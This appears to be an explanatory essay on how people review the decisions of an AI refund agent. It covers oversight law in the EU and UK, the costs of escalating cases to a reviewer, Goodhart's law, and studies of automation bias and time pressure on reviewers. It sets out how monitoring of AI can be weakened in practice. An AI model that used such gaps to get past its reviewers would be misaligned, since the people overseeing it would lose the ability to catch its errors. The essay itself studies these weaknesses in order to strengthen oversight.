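This evidence doesn't prove that removing reviewers would improve decisions. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people caught automated systems' mistakes, and warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has defined what it needs to work. Green also rejects letting algorithms run on their own. Most of his evidence on oversight is bleak, but he mentions a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

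A reviewer who misses half the mistakes can still be worth the wages. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 refunds the agent escalates each month are wrong, and each wrong one costs the company $100. Reviewers who catch half of them prevent $10,000 in losses, and their work costs $4,000. The company saves money as long as they don't also reject many refunds that customers were owed.

The calculation changes if the company becomes less careful because it has reviewers. Suppose managers loosen the agent's limits, trusting reviewers to catch the extra mistakes, and the number of wrong refunds rises to 400. Reviewers who still catch half now let 200 through, as many as would have gone out under the old limits with no review. The company feels safer, but it spends $4,000 a month on review without reducing the number of wrong refunds that go out. A fallible reviewer is therefore better than none only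 if the agent's powers stay the same, or grow no faster than the reviewer's proven ability to catch its errors.

Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing, provide evidence that the proposed human review works, and submit both for public approval. Where an algorithm has been shown to be trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, he would let it decide mostly or entirely alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

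### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they don't yet apply. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and certain regulated products. An agent that decides ordinary shop refunds would probably fall outside them. Amendments postponing the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

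The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page is mainly about how providers design their systems. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in this list, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. Article 14 has no rule on how long a review should take, how many cases one person may handle or what targets an employer may set. The closest it comes to a staffing rule is requiring two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications.

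The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sets the targets. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". A court might decide that support includes enough time, but Article 26 doesn't mention time, workload or targets. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

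A provider could close part of this gap by limiting each reviewer's caseload in the system's instructions, which deployers must follow. But a provider that earns a fee for every case handled without human involvement has little reason to set such a limit. Technical standards could also add detail, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

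Companies can't avoid these duties just by adding a reviewer. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, human oversight alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Green warns that the word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a person who approves everything. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators have tried to prevent this by insisting that the person must have the authority to reverse the decision and must know enough to assess all the relevant information.

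Article 22 sets no minimum review time and doesn't mention workload or targets. Still, a reviewer who has no time to open the file can't weigh all the relevant data, so a short enough time limit could turn a reviewed decision into a solely automated one.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it riskier to rely on token human review. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse credit. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee formally makes the final decision. The court set no standard for reviewers' time, workload or targets.

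The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", but doesn't specify how much time reviewers need or how many cases they can handle, and it doesn't regulate their targets.

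Green reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned in earlier guidance from 2020 that if reviewers agree with a system too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. That gives an organisation a reason to investigate a very low override rate. It would be a poor reason to set a minimum rate, because reviewers should usually agree with an agent that is usually right. Green adds that if a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

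Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organisations to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also advises them to train the people who give approval and to check regularly that their oversight still works. These checks could reveal that reviewers have too many cases, but the framework is voluntary, so it sets no binding limit on workloads or targets.

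### Which metrics weaken which conditions

A time limit on each review mainly restricts the reviewer's epistemic access. If reading the order history and the customer's messages takes two minutes, a reviewer with a one-minute limit has to decide without some of the evidence. If she works without breaks to meet the limit, she may also lose self-control.

How much a reviewer can learn in a minute depends partly on the tools. In another of the fruit-fly tasks that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls, and he could see at a glance if that wasn't happening. With a graph like that, an employer could shorten reviews without reducing what the reviewer knows about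 the most obvious failures. But the graph could look normal even if the agent had attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. If a time limit left the reviewer only enough time to glance at the graph, the reviewer would miss that error.

An escalation target affects reviewers' causal power and intentions. If the refund team halves its escalations by raising the amount the agent can pay out alone, even skilled and careful reviewers lose the chance to stop the payments that are no longer escalated. Reviewers may also lose knowledge over time. According to the World Economic Forum's article, people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work themselves, and reviewers who see fewer cases get less practice unless their employer provides it another way.

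When people can choose whether to step in, the target also gives them a reason not to. A supervisor who suspects a refund is wrong has to weigh the customer's interest against the team's figures, much as the hiring manager has to weigh fairness against picking the strongest candidates. Her formal right to take over any case may be unchanged, but if every takeover counts against her team and her manager asks her to justify it, she has less authority in practice than her job description suggests.

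## What follows when review time is measured and missed errors are not?

A shorter review or a lower escalation rate can weaken oversight and still be worthwhile if the human time saved is worth more than the extra mistakes cost. Counting human minutes isn't enough to tell whether it is, because the count leaves out the cost of mistakes.

### When is it worth asking a person?

Suppose an agent has reached a decision about a refund and can either carry it out or escalate it. Four quantities determine which is cheaper:

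- *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong.
- *d* is the reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong decisions shown to her that she stops.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody stops.
- *c* is the cost of the review.

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it escalates, the company pays *c* whatever happens, and it still suffers the loss when the agent is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which has a probability of *p* × (1 − *d*). Escalating is therefore cheaper when

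*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

Subtracting *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* from both sides leaves the escalation rule:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents. A three-minute review costs the refund company $2. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and each uncaught error costs $150, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2 ÷ (0.7 × 150), or about 1.9%.

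*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worth its cost when the software's chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review. Replacing *r* with *p* × (1 − *d*) gives the rule above, but *r* can also include mistakes the reviewer introduces. If she spoils 1% of the correct decisions she sees, and each of those mistakes also costs $150, the refund agent should escalate only when its chance of error is above about 3.3%.

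The idea goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which gave the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the best guess is greater than a fixed cost of abstaining. In the notation above, that is *p* × *L* > *c*, which is the escalation rule with a reviewer who never misses an error.

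*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) later replaced Chow's fixed penalty for deferring with one that depends on whether the expert reviewer is wrong. Consulting the reviewer can also add a penalty of its own. If it doesn't, and all errors are equally bad, the system should defer whenever the reviewer is more likely than the system to be right.

Applying the rule requires an estimate of *p*, and an agent's own estimate may be poor. *Act or Escalate?* tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. An overconfident agent escalates too rarely even if the company has set every other quantity correctly.

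Builders often use cruder rules that don't rely on confidence alone. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also escalates any irreversible action and any action above a spending limit, however confident the agent is. Both conditions are rough proxies for a large *L*. The detection rate may also change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as escalations accumulate.

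### Leaving the loss off the books

A company that records the cost of review but not the loss from errors in effect sets *L* to zero. The left side of the escalation rule is then zero for every case and can never exceed *c*, so the best escalation rate is zero whether the agent is wrong 1% or 50% of the time. By the same reasoning, the best review length is also zero.

Few companies would eliminate escalations entirely, because managers know that mistakes matter even when no report includes them. But measuring only review time gives them no reason to stop cutting, since reducing the escalation rate from 10% to zero looks just as good as reducing it from 20% to 10%.

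A target also implicitly sets a dollar value on errors. Franc and colleagues analyse a system that must decide a fixed share of cases by itself and make as few costly errors as possible within that limit. The best policy still hands over the most doubtful cases, but the required share determines how doubtful a case must be, regardless of what handing it over costs. Suppose a 10% cap on escalations forces the refund agent to keep cases in which it has a 5% chance of being wrong. With three-minute reviews, that makes sense only if an error costs less than 2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7), or about $57, and a manager may approve the cap even if they would never agree to that figure.

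### A cut in review time that loses money

Suppose the refund agent gets 200 of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong. Of these, 120 are among the 2,000 cases it escalates, and the other 80 go out without review. Each uncaught error costs the company $150. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors in escalated cases when they have 3 minutes per case, and 40% when they have 1.5 minutes. These catch rates are assumed, and experiments would be needed to measure how much real reviewers miss under time pressure.

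| | 3 minutes per review | 1.5 minutes per review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 84 | 48 | 0 |
| Errors not caught | 116 | 152 | 200 |
| Cost of reviewers | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Cost of uncaught errors | $17,400 | $22,800 | $30,000 |
| Total cost | $21,400 | $24,800 | $30,000 |

Halving the review time saves $2,000 in wages but lets through 36 more errors, which cost $5,400, so the company is $3,400 a month worse off. A manager whose report covers only review time would see just the saving. To that manager, having no review would look best, although it is the most expensive choice.

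The same cut would be right for a company whose mistakes cost less. It saves $2,000 and lets 36 more errors through, so it is worthwhile if each error costs less than about $56. If the company sells phone cases and loses $30 on each wrong refund, the extra errors cost $1,080 and the company ends up $920 better off than with three-minute reviews.

The break-even cost per error also rises as the agent improves. If only 40 of the escalated decisions were wrong, shorter reviews would let 12 more errors through and would save money unless each error cost more than about $167. A cut in review time that loses money this year could therefore save money next year with a better agent, but the company can't tell unless it knows how many escalated decisions are wrong.

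The longer reviews are worth the extra wages. The second minute and a half costs $2,000 and catches 36 more errors, or about $56 for each $150 loss avoided. Even a manager who counts caught errors can miss this if they judge reviews by the average wage cost per error caught, which is about $48 for the longer reviews and $42 for the shorter ones.

Some refunds still aren't worth reviewing. The 8,000 refunds the agent keeps contain 80 errors, so each has a 1% chance of being wrong. A three-minute review of one costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of $1.05.

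### How rewards for speed affect care

The refund manager in the example orders shorter reviews. A company can also get shorter reviews by paying reviewers for speed and letting them decide how carefully to look. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can go wrong even if the employer measures speed perfectly.

In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others more burdensome. The employer can measure only some of the tasks. A reward for a measured task makes her work harder on it but draws her attention from the unmeasured ones. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

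With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for her attention, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the best reward shrinks as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable, sometimes to zero or below. If one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and a stronger reward makes sense.

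A refund reviewer is measured on speed but not on careful checking. The two compete because each minute spent reading the customer's messages lengthens the review. The more an uncaught error costs, the larger *B*₂ becomes and the weaker the reward for speed should be.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which it is best to offer no bonus. A homeowner hires a remodelling contractor and can measure his punctuality but not his attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if the contractor ignores detail, and that he will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides it. Under a fixed price, he can divide his time as the owner wishes. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality makes time spent on it worth more to him than time spent on detail, so he spends all his time on punctuality and the job is worthless.

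Real workers are rarely that indifferent, so a small bonus for speed would probably shift only some of their effort. But the model fits how building contracts are written. Bonuses and penalties for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but rare in home remodelling, where they usually can't.

Sometimes an employer can avoid the problem by giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this may not work when a worker can always trade attention to detail for speed within the same task. Reviewing is such a task, because the reviewer decides when to stop reading the file.

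*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) provides some direct evidence for the model. Hong and colleagues studied a bonus for quantity in Chinese factories and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Among workers whose base pay was a flat wage, quantity rose substantially and quality fell sharply. Among those already on piece rates, quantity rose only slightly and quality didn't change.

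Reviewers on an hourly wage resemble the flat-wage group, so a new bonus for speed could have a large effect on them. Reviewers already paid by volume might react less, perhaps because they already work fast. Neither effect is certain, since Hong and colleagues say most earlier studies had not found such clear evidence of workers trading quality for quantity.

### Goodhart's law

Many people would call a harmful target for review time an example of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*). The economist Charles Goodhart had written in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

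The saying covers four kinds of failure, according to a classification summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). The causal kind is the most relevant here. Two things may move together without one causing the other, so changing the first does nothing to the second. At Anthropic, for example, a better agent could explain both the fall in interventions and the rise in successful tasks. If a manager saw this pattern and ordered people to intervene less, interventions would fall, but the agent would not improve.

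In the extremal form, another of the four, a relationship that holds in the normal range fails beyond it. Cutting reviews from ten minutes to five might remove only delays and distractions, which would persuade managers that shorter is better. A further cut to thirty seconds would remove the checking. In the adversarial form, someone games the measure, as a vendor that charges for each resolution might.

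Goodhart's law doesn't always hold. To study when it does, El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a score as the true goal plus a gap, and ask what happens when someone picks the options with the highest scores. If the gap follows a bell curve, the score becomes a worse guide only very slowly. If the gap is usually small but occasionally enormous, and is more prone to extremes than the goal is, the highest scores tend to come from the largest gaps, and pushing the score further can harm the goal.

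El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the gap is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They call the law "benign" when the score stops being informative but the goal keeps improving. In one of their examples, where the gap is occasionally enormous, optimizing for the score drives the goal to its lowest possible value.

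For a review team, the score is the recorded saving, the goal is the saving left after losses from missed errors, and the gap is those losses, which nobody records. The comparison is only approximate, because a recorded saving can't exceed the wage bill. Still, the results suggest a target for review time is most dangerous where missed errors are usually trivial but very occasionally disastrous.

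### When a time target does little harm

The argument against time targets depends on the manager not seeing the errors. Suppose the finance department checks refunds against returned parcels every week and charges each wrong payment to the refund team. The manager then sees $5,400 in new losses beside $2,000 in savings and has good reason to restore the longer reviews. OpenAI's coding team had a similar safeguard, because the engineers who skipped reviews also had to clean up the poor code.

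The argument is also weaker if reviewers care about accuracy for its own sake. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, and that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking without extra pay. A conscientious reviewer may ignore a small bonus for speed when a case looks wrong, but being conscientious helps less when the time limit is fixed. If the software moves to the next case after 90 seconds, she can't read the rest of the file even if she wants to.

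Finally, the time removed may have been wasted. If reviewers spent half of each review waiting for order records to load, faster software would save $2,000 a month without letting more errors through. Some loss of detection is also acceptable. At $150 per error, the saving covers about 13 more missed errors, so halving the review time still saves money if detection falls from 70% to 60%, but loses money if it falls below about 59%. Managers therefore need to know the detection rate before and after the cut, which they can't get from a record of review times.

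### Losses that come late, rarely or to someone else

Losses from missed errors can come after the period in which the manager has to meet the target. If the refund team shortens its reviews in March, the saving appears in the first quarter's figures. People who file false claims may not notice until summer that more of their claims succeed, and by then the manager may have collected a bonus or changed jobs.

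Holmstrom and Milgrom use this kind of delay to explain a difference between fast-food restaurants. Franchisees at firms such as McDonald's and Burger King paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profits. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant to raise this year's sales also loses part of its future value. A salaried manager wouldn't bear that loss, so the company avoids giving managers a strong incentive to do the same. By the same logic, a bonus for short reviews is riskier if the person who earns it won't bear the consequences of errors that appear later.

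When losses are rare, a bad policy can look successful for a long time. Suppose shorter reviews save $24,000 a year in wages but let through one additional $100,000 error every two years on average. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, about twice the saving. If these errors occur at random, there is about a 60% chance that none will occur in the first year, and the company would then probably conclude that the shorter reviews had worked.

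Checking more cases helps only if the errors aren't too rare. Lonkar shows that after *n* independent cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free cases, which the refund team handles in six weeks. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases, or more than twelve years of the team's work. Someone would also have to establish the right answer in every case. Lonkar warns that cases from the same source are often not independent, which raises the number needed.

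Better records can eventually reveal losses that are rare or appear late, but they don't change a company's incentives when someone else bears the loss. A wrong refund decision can mean paying a customer who was owed nothing or refusing one who was owed $150. The wrong refusal costs the customer $150 and may cost the company nothing.

Suppose 24 of the 36 additional errors are wrongful refusals. The company loses $1,800 on the other 12 and saves $2,000 in wages, so it gains $200 a month while its customers lose $3,600. The combined loss is still $3,400, but the company's accounts correctly show a profit. The cut would stop being profitable if enough refused customers complained successfully or took their business elsewhere, or if a regulator fined the company.

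Some losses to other people have no obvious price. A shorter review saves minutes, but the man Detroit police wrongly arrested lost his liberty. Franc and colleagues note that Chow's approach is hard to apply when the losses from errors and abstentions are in different units. An alternative they analyse caps the expected loss on the cases the system decides itself, and lets it decide as many as it can within that limit. Nobody then has to put a price on a review, though someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. If the people who set the limit also save the wages, they have a reason to set it too high.

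## How well do people monitor a system that is usually right?

The refund example assumed that reviewers catch 70% of wrong decisions in three minutes and 40% in half that time. Researchers have studied for decades how well people catch the errors of machines that are usually right. People miss many of these errors, even when their time isn't limited.

### Watching gauges in a flight simulator

An early aviation study, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gave 24 adults three tasks in a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while software watched four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and participants had to catch any that the software missed. In one group, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some participants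 and 9 for others. In the other group, it alternated between those two rates.

The difference between the groups was not significant in the first block. In every later block, people using software whose reliability stayed constant caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed, while those whose software varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80%. Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected the gap because they thought people using automation with constant reliability would form a view of it early and stop questioning it. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

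*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in the same kind of simulation. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

Complacency doesn't require a target for spending less time on monitoring, since nobody in these experiments had one. In the 1992 instructions, however, the researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because software would handle the gauges, though participants still had to supervise it. An employer who treats review as overhead and fills reviewers' days with other work creates a similar competition for attention.

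### Following an aid against better evidence

People who rely on an automated aid can make two kinds of error. In an omission error, they overlook a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid even though better evidence contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both among 80 students in another flight simulation.

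Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none of them.

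The students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't explain these results. Telling refund reviewers that their agent makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check its work.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. A company that looked only at these totals would be right to keep the aid, but it wouldn't learn how poorly people compensated when it failed. Professionals have the same difficulty. The World Economic Forum article on oversight cites error rates of around 55% among pilots in simulator studies, in situations where they could have checked the information they needed.

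### When errors become rare

As an agent improves, its reviewers see fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, which used an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In later studies of other tasks, lowering prevalence alone raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

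Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers were more likely to miss a road hazard when hazards were rare.

Eye-tracking studies help explain the misses. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. This adjustment is partly sensible, since "nothing wrong" is a good guess when nearly every case is fine, but it becomes a poor policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

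Reviewing refunds is probably more like this kind of search than like watching gauges. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas a signal in a traditional attention test soon disappears. A refund file also stays open, so the reviewer could keep reading but may stop because the last fifty files were fine. But looking for a shape in an image is different from comparing a customer's story with an order history, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

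More time alone might not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including making people respond more slowly. The only change that increased detection of rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also led to more false alarms. But Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which forced delays made people less biased towards answering "absent", so the evidence on slowing people down is mixed.

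Feedback can even make people worse at spotting rare targets. It mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct, so people become more inclined to say it again. In one road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when participants received feedback. A refund company that confirmed every correct approval might make its reviewers more inclined to approve.

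In the refund example, suppose the agent improves so that only 40 of the 2,000 escalated decisions are wrong instead of 120. If reviewers still caught 70% of the errors, they would stop 28, saving $4,200 at $150 each, for $4,000 in wages. If they caught only 40% because errors were rarer, they would stop 16, saving $2,400, which is less than their wages. The company would still be better off than before the agent improved, because 24 errors would get past reviewers instead of 36.

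The low-prevalence effect is also an argument for escalating fewer cases. Suppose the original agent escalated only its 1,000 most doubtful cases, and these contained 110 of the 120 errors. The company would save $2,000 in wages. Errors would make up 11% of the queue instead of 6%, and reviewers might pay closer attention as a result. To stop as many errors as before, they would need to catch about 76% of the ones they saw, up from 70%. Most laboratory studies use 50% as their baseline, so it isn't clear how much a rise from 6% to 11% would help.

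### Holding people accountable for accuracy

Reviewers who are given an efficiency target learn that speed matters. Researchers have more often tested the effect of stressing accuracy, by holding people accountable for their decisions or rewarding them for being right, and the results are inconsistent.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on these errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance did make fewer errors, but this link comes from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. An employer who tells reviewers they are responsible for errors may not make them feel responsible.

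Accountability seemed to help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, an experiment with 52 students. They tried to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors overall, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. People who see an aid fail 40% of the time are often reminded to check it, so the result may not apply to an agent that is wrong 2% of the time.

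Another experiment, *Check the box!*, looked at how people checked an AI system's output when choosing job candidates. The researchers made one group aware that the system made errors and gave another responsibility for the decision. A control group received neither treatment.

| First task, averages | Control | Aware of errors | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Seconds on second-level information | 234 | 121 | 207 |
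| Seconds on second-level details | 48 | 74 | 55 |
| Clicks on second-level details | 12.5 | 22.1 | 14.5 |

Responsibility barely changed how much people looked at the details. The group that knew about errors looked at the details more, but spent about half as long as the control group on the broader information. A manager who tracked only the time spent on the broader information would have concluded that this group checked less. People within each group varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Closer checking also doesn't guarantee that people catch more errors.

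*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often, though it describes this as a trend rather than a firm result. People who can't check an answer themselves may see the AI as the safer choice when more is at stake. If so, someone reviewing a large refund needs evidence she can use to check the AI's answer, as well as more time.

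*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared equal and unequal rewards for finding different targets. Unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets faster and more accurately, but when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. A bonus for catching errors might therefore make refund reviewers more attentive, though not as attentive as they would be if errors were common.

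These experiments can't show what a reward for speed would do. A speed target might change behaviour more reliably than an accuracy target does, because anyone can stop reading sooner, but a reviewer who wants to find an error may not know how.

### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot. The researchers used hidden instructions to control whether the chatbot gave right or wrong answers.

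People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. Access to it raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points over working alone when the chatbot was right, and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reported that participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

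Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined step but keeps control of the reasoning. A reviewer who approves a refund because the agent's explanation sounds right has surrendered in this sense, even though she formally makes the decision.

In one experiment, Shaw and Nave also put people under time pressure. Correct advice from the chatbot made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. In another experiment, they rewarded people for each correct answer and gave feedback after each question. These participants were far more likely to question and override wrong advice, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work. Wrong advice still reduced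 their accuracy.

This is encouraging evidence that what people gain from being right affects how they treat an AI's answer. But participants received the reward and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Most reviewers also get no immediate feedback, and someone who approves a wrong refund may never hear about it. If the agent is nearly always right, even a reviewer who gets prompt feedback would mostly learn that approving was correct, which brings back the problem Caruso and colleagues describe.

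People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who enjoy thinking problems through and reason well were more likely to notice an error. A manager who ranked reviewers by speed could easily prefer those who trust AI more.

### What time pressure does to reviewers

Researchers can reproduce a time limit in a laboratory more easily than any other part of an efficiency metric. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people answered correctly 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the difference came from missed targets. The miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher under high pressure, while the false alarm rate was 4.0 points higher. This supports the assumption in the refund example that shorter reviews catch fewer errors, but it doesn't establish how many fewer.

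*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) directly tested how well people reject a machine's wrong answers, which is a different skill from finding a weapon in a suitcase. In the study, 129 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then made a final decision. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

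| Viewing time | Decisions changed after seeing the system's answer | Final accuracy on all pairs | Relative fall in accuracy where the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14.8% | 79.8% | 31.1% |
| 5 seconds | 17.0% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 2 seconds | 17.7% | 77.6% | 44.4% |

People relied more on the system when they had less time. The last column compares their accuracy before and after they saw the system's wrong answer. The drop in accuracy looks larger under time pressure, but the difference between the time limits wasn't statistically significant. Each time limit included only two system errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

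Final accuracy barely changed with viewing time because the system was usually right and people relied on it more when they had less time. A company that checked only overall accuracy might conclude that cutting review time had done no harm, and wouldn't notice that its reviewers were contributing less independent judgment. In this experiment, the average person would have been more accurate by accepting every answer from the system, which would have given 92.3% accuracy. People overruled many correct answers and also failed to correct wrong ones.

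When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer in 33% of cases where they had rated their own answer a guess, but in 6.7% of cases where they had rated it definite. This suggests that haste could let errors through, since a reviewer who has had time to form a firm view is probably harder to mislead. The comparison doesn't prove that confidence protected people, because the cases that left them guessing were also harder.

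Hua and colleagues tested people without professional experience, who could not look at the photographs again once the system's answer appeared. The time limits were also many times shorter than the passport-control targets the researchers mention, which are 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. Each time, half of the images had a time limit. The AI was a real detection system that made substantial errors on about half of the images.

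The pathologists did better overall with the AI, and its help offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of AI-assisted assessments, a pathologist who had been on the correct side of an important 25% threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate. The pathologists also relied significantly more on the AI when their time was limited.

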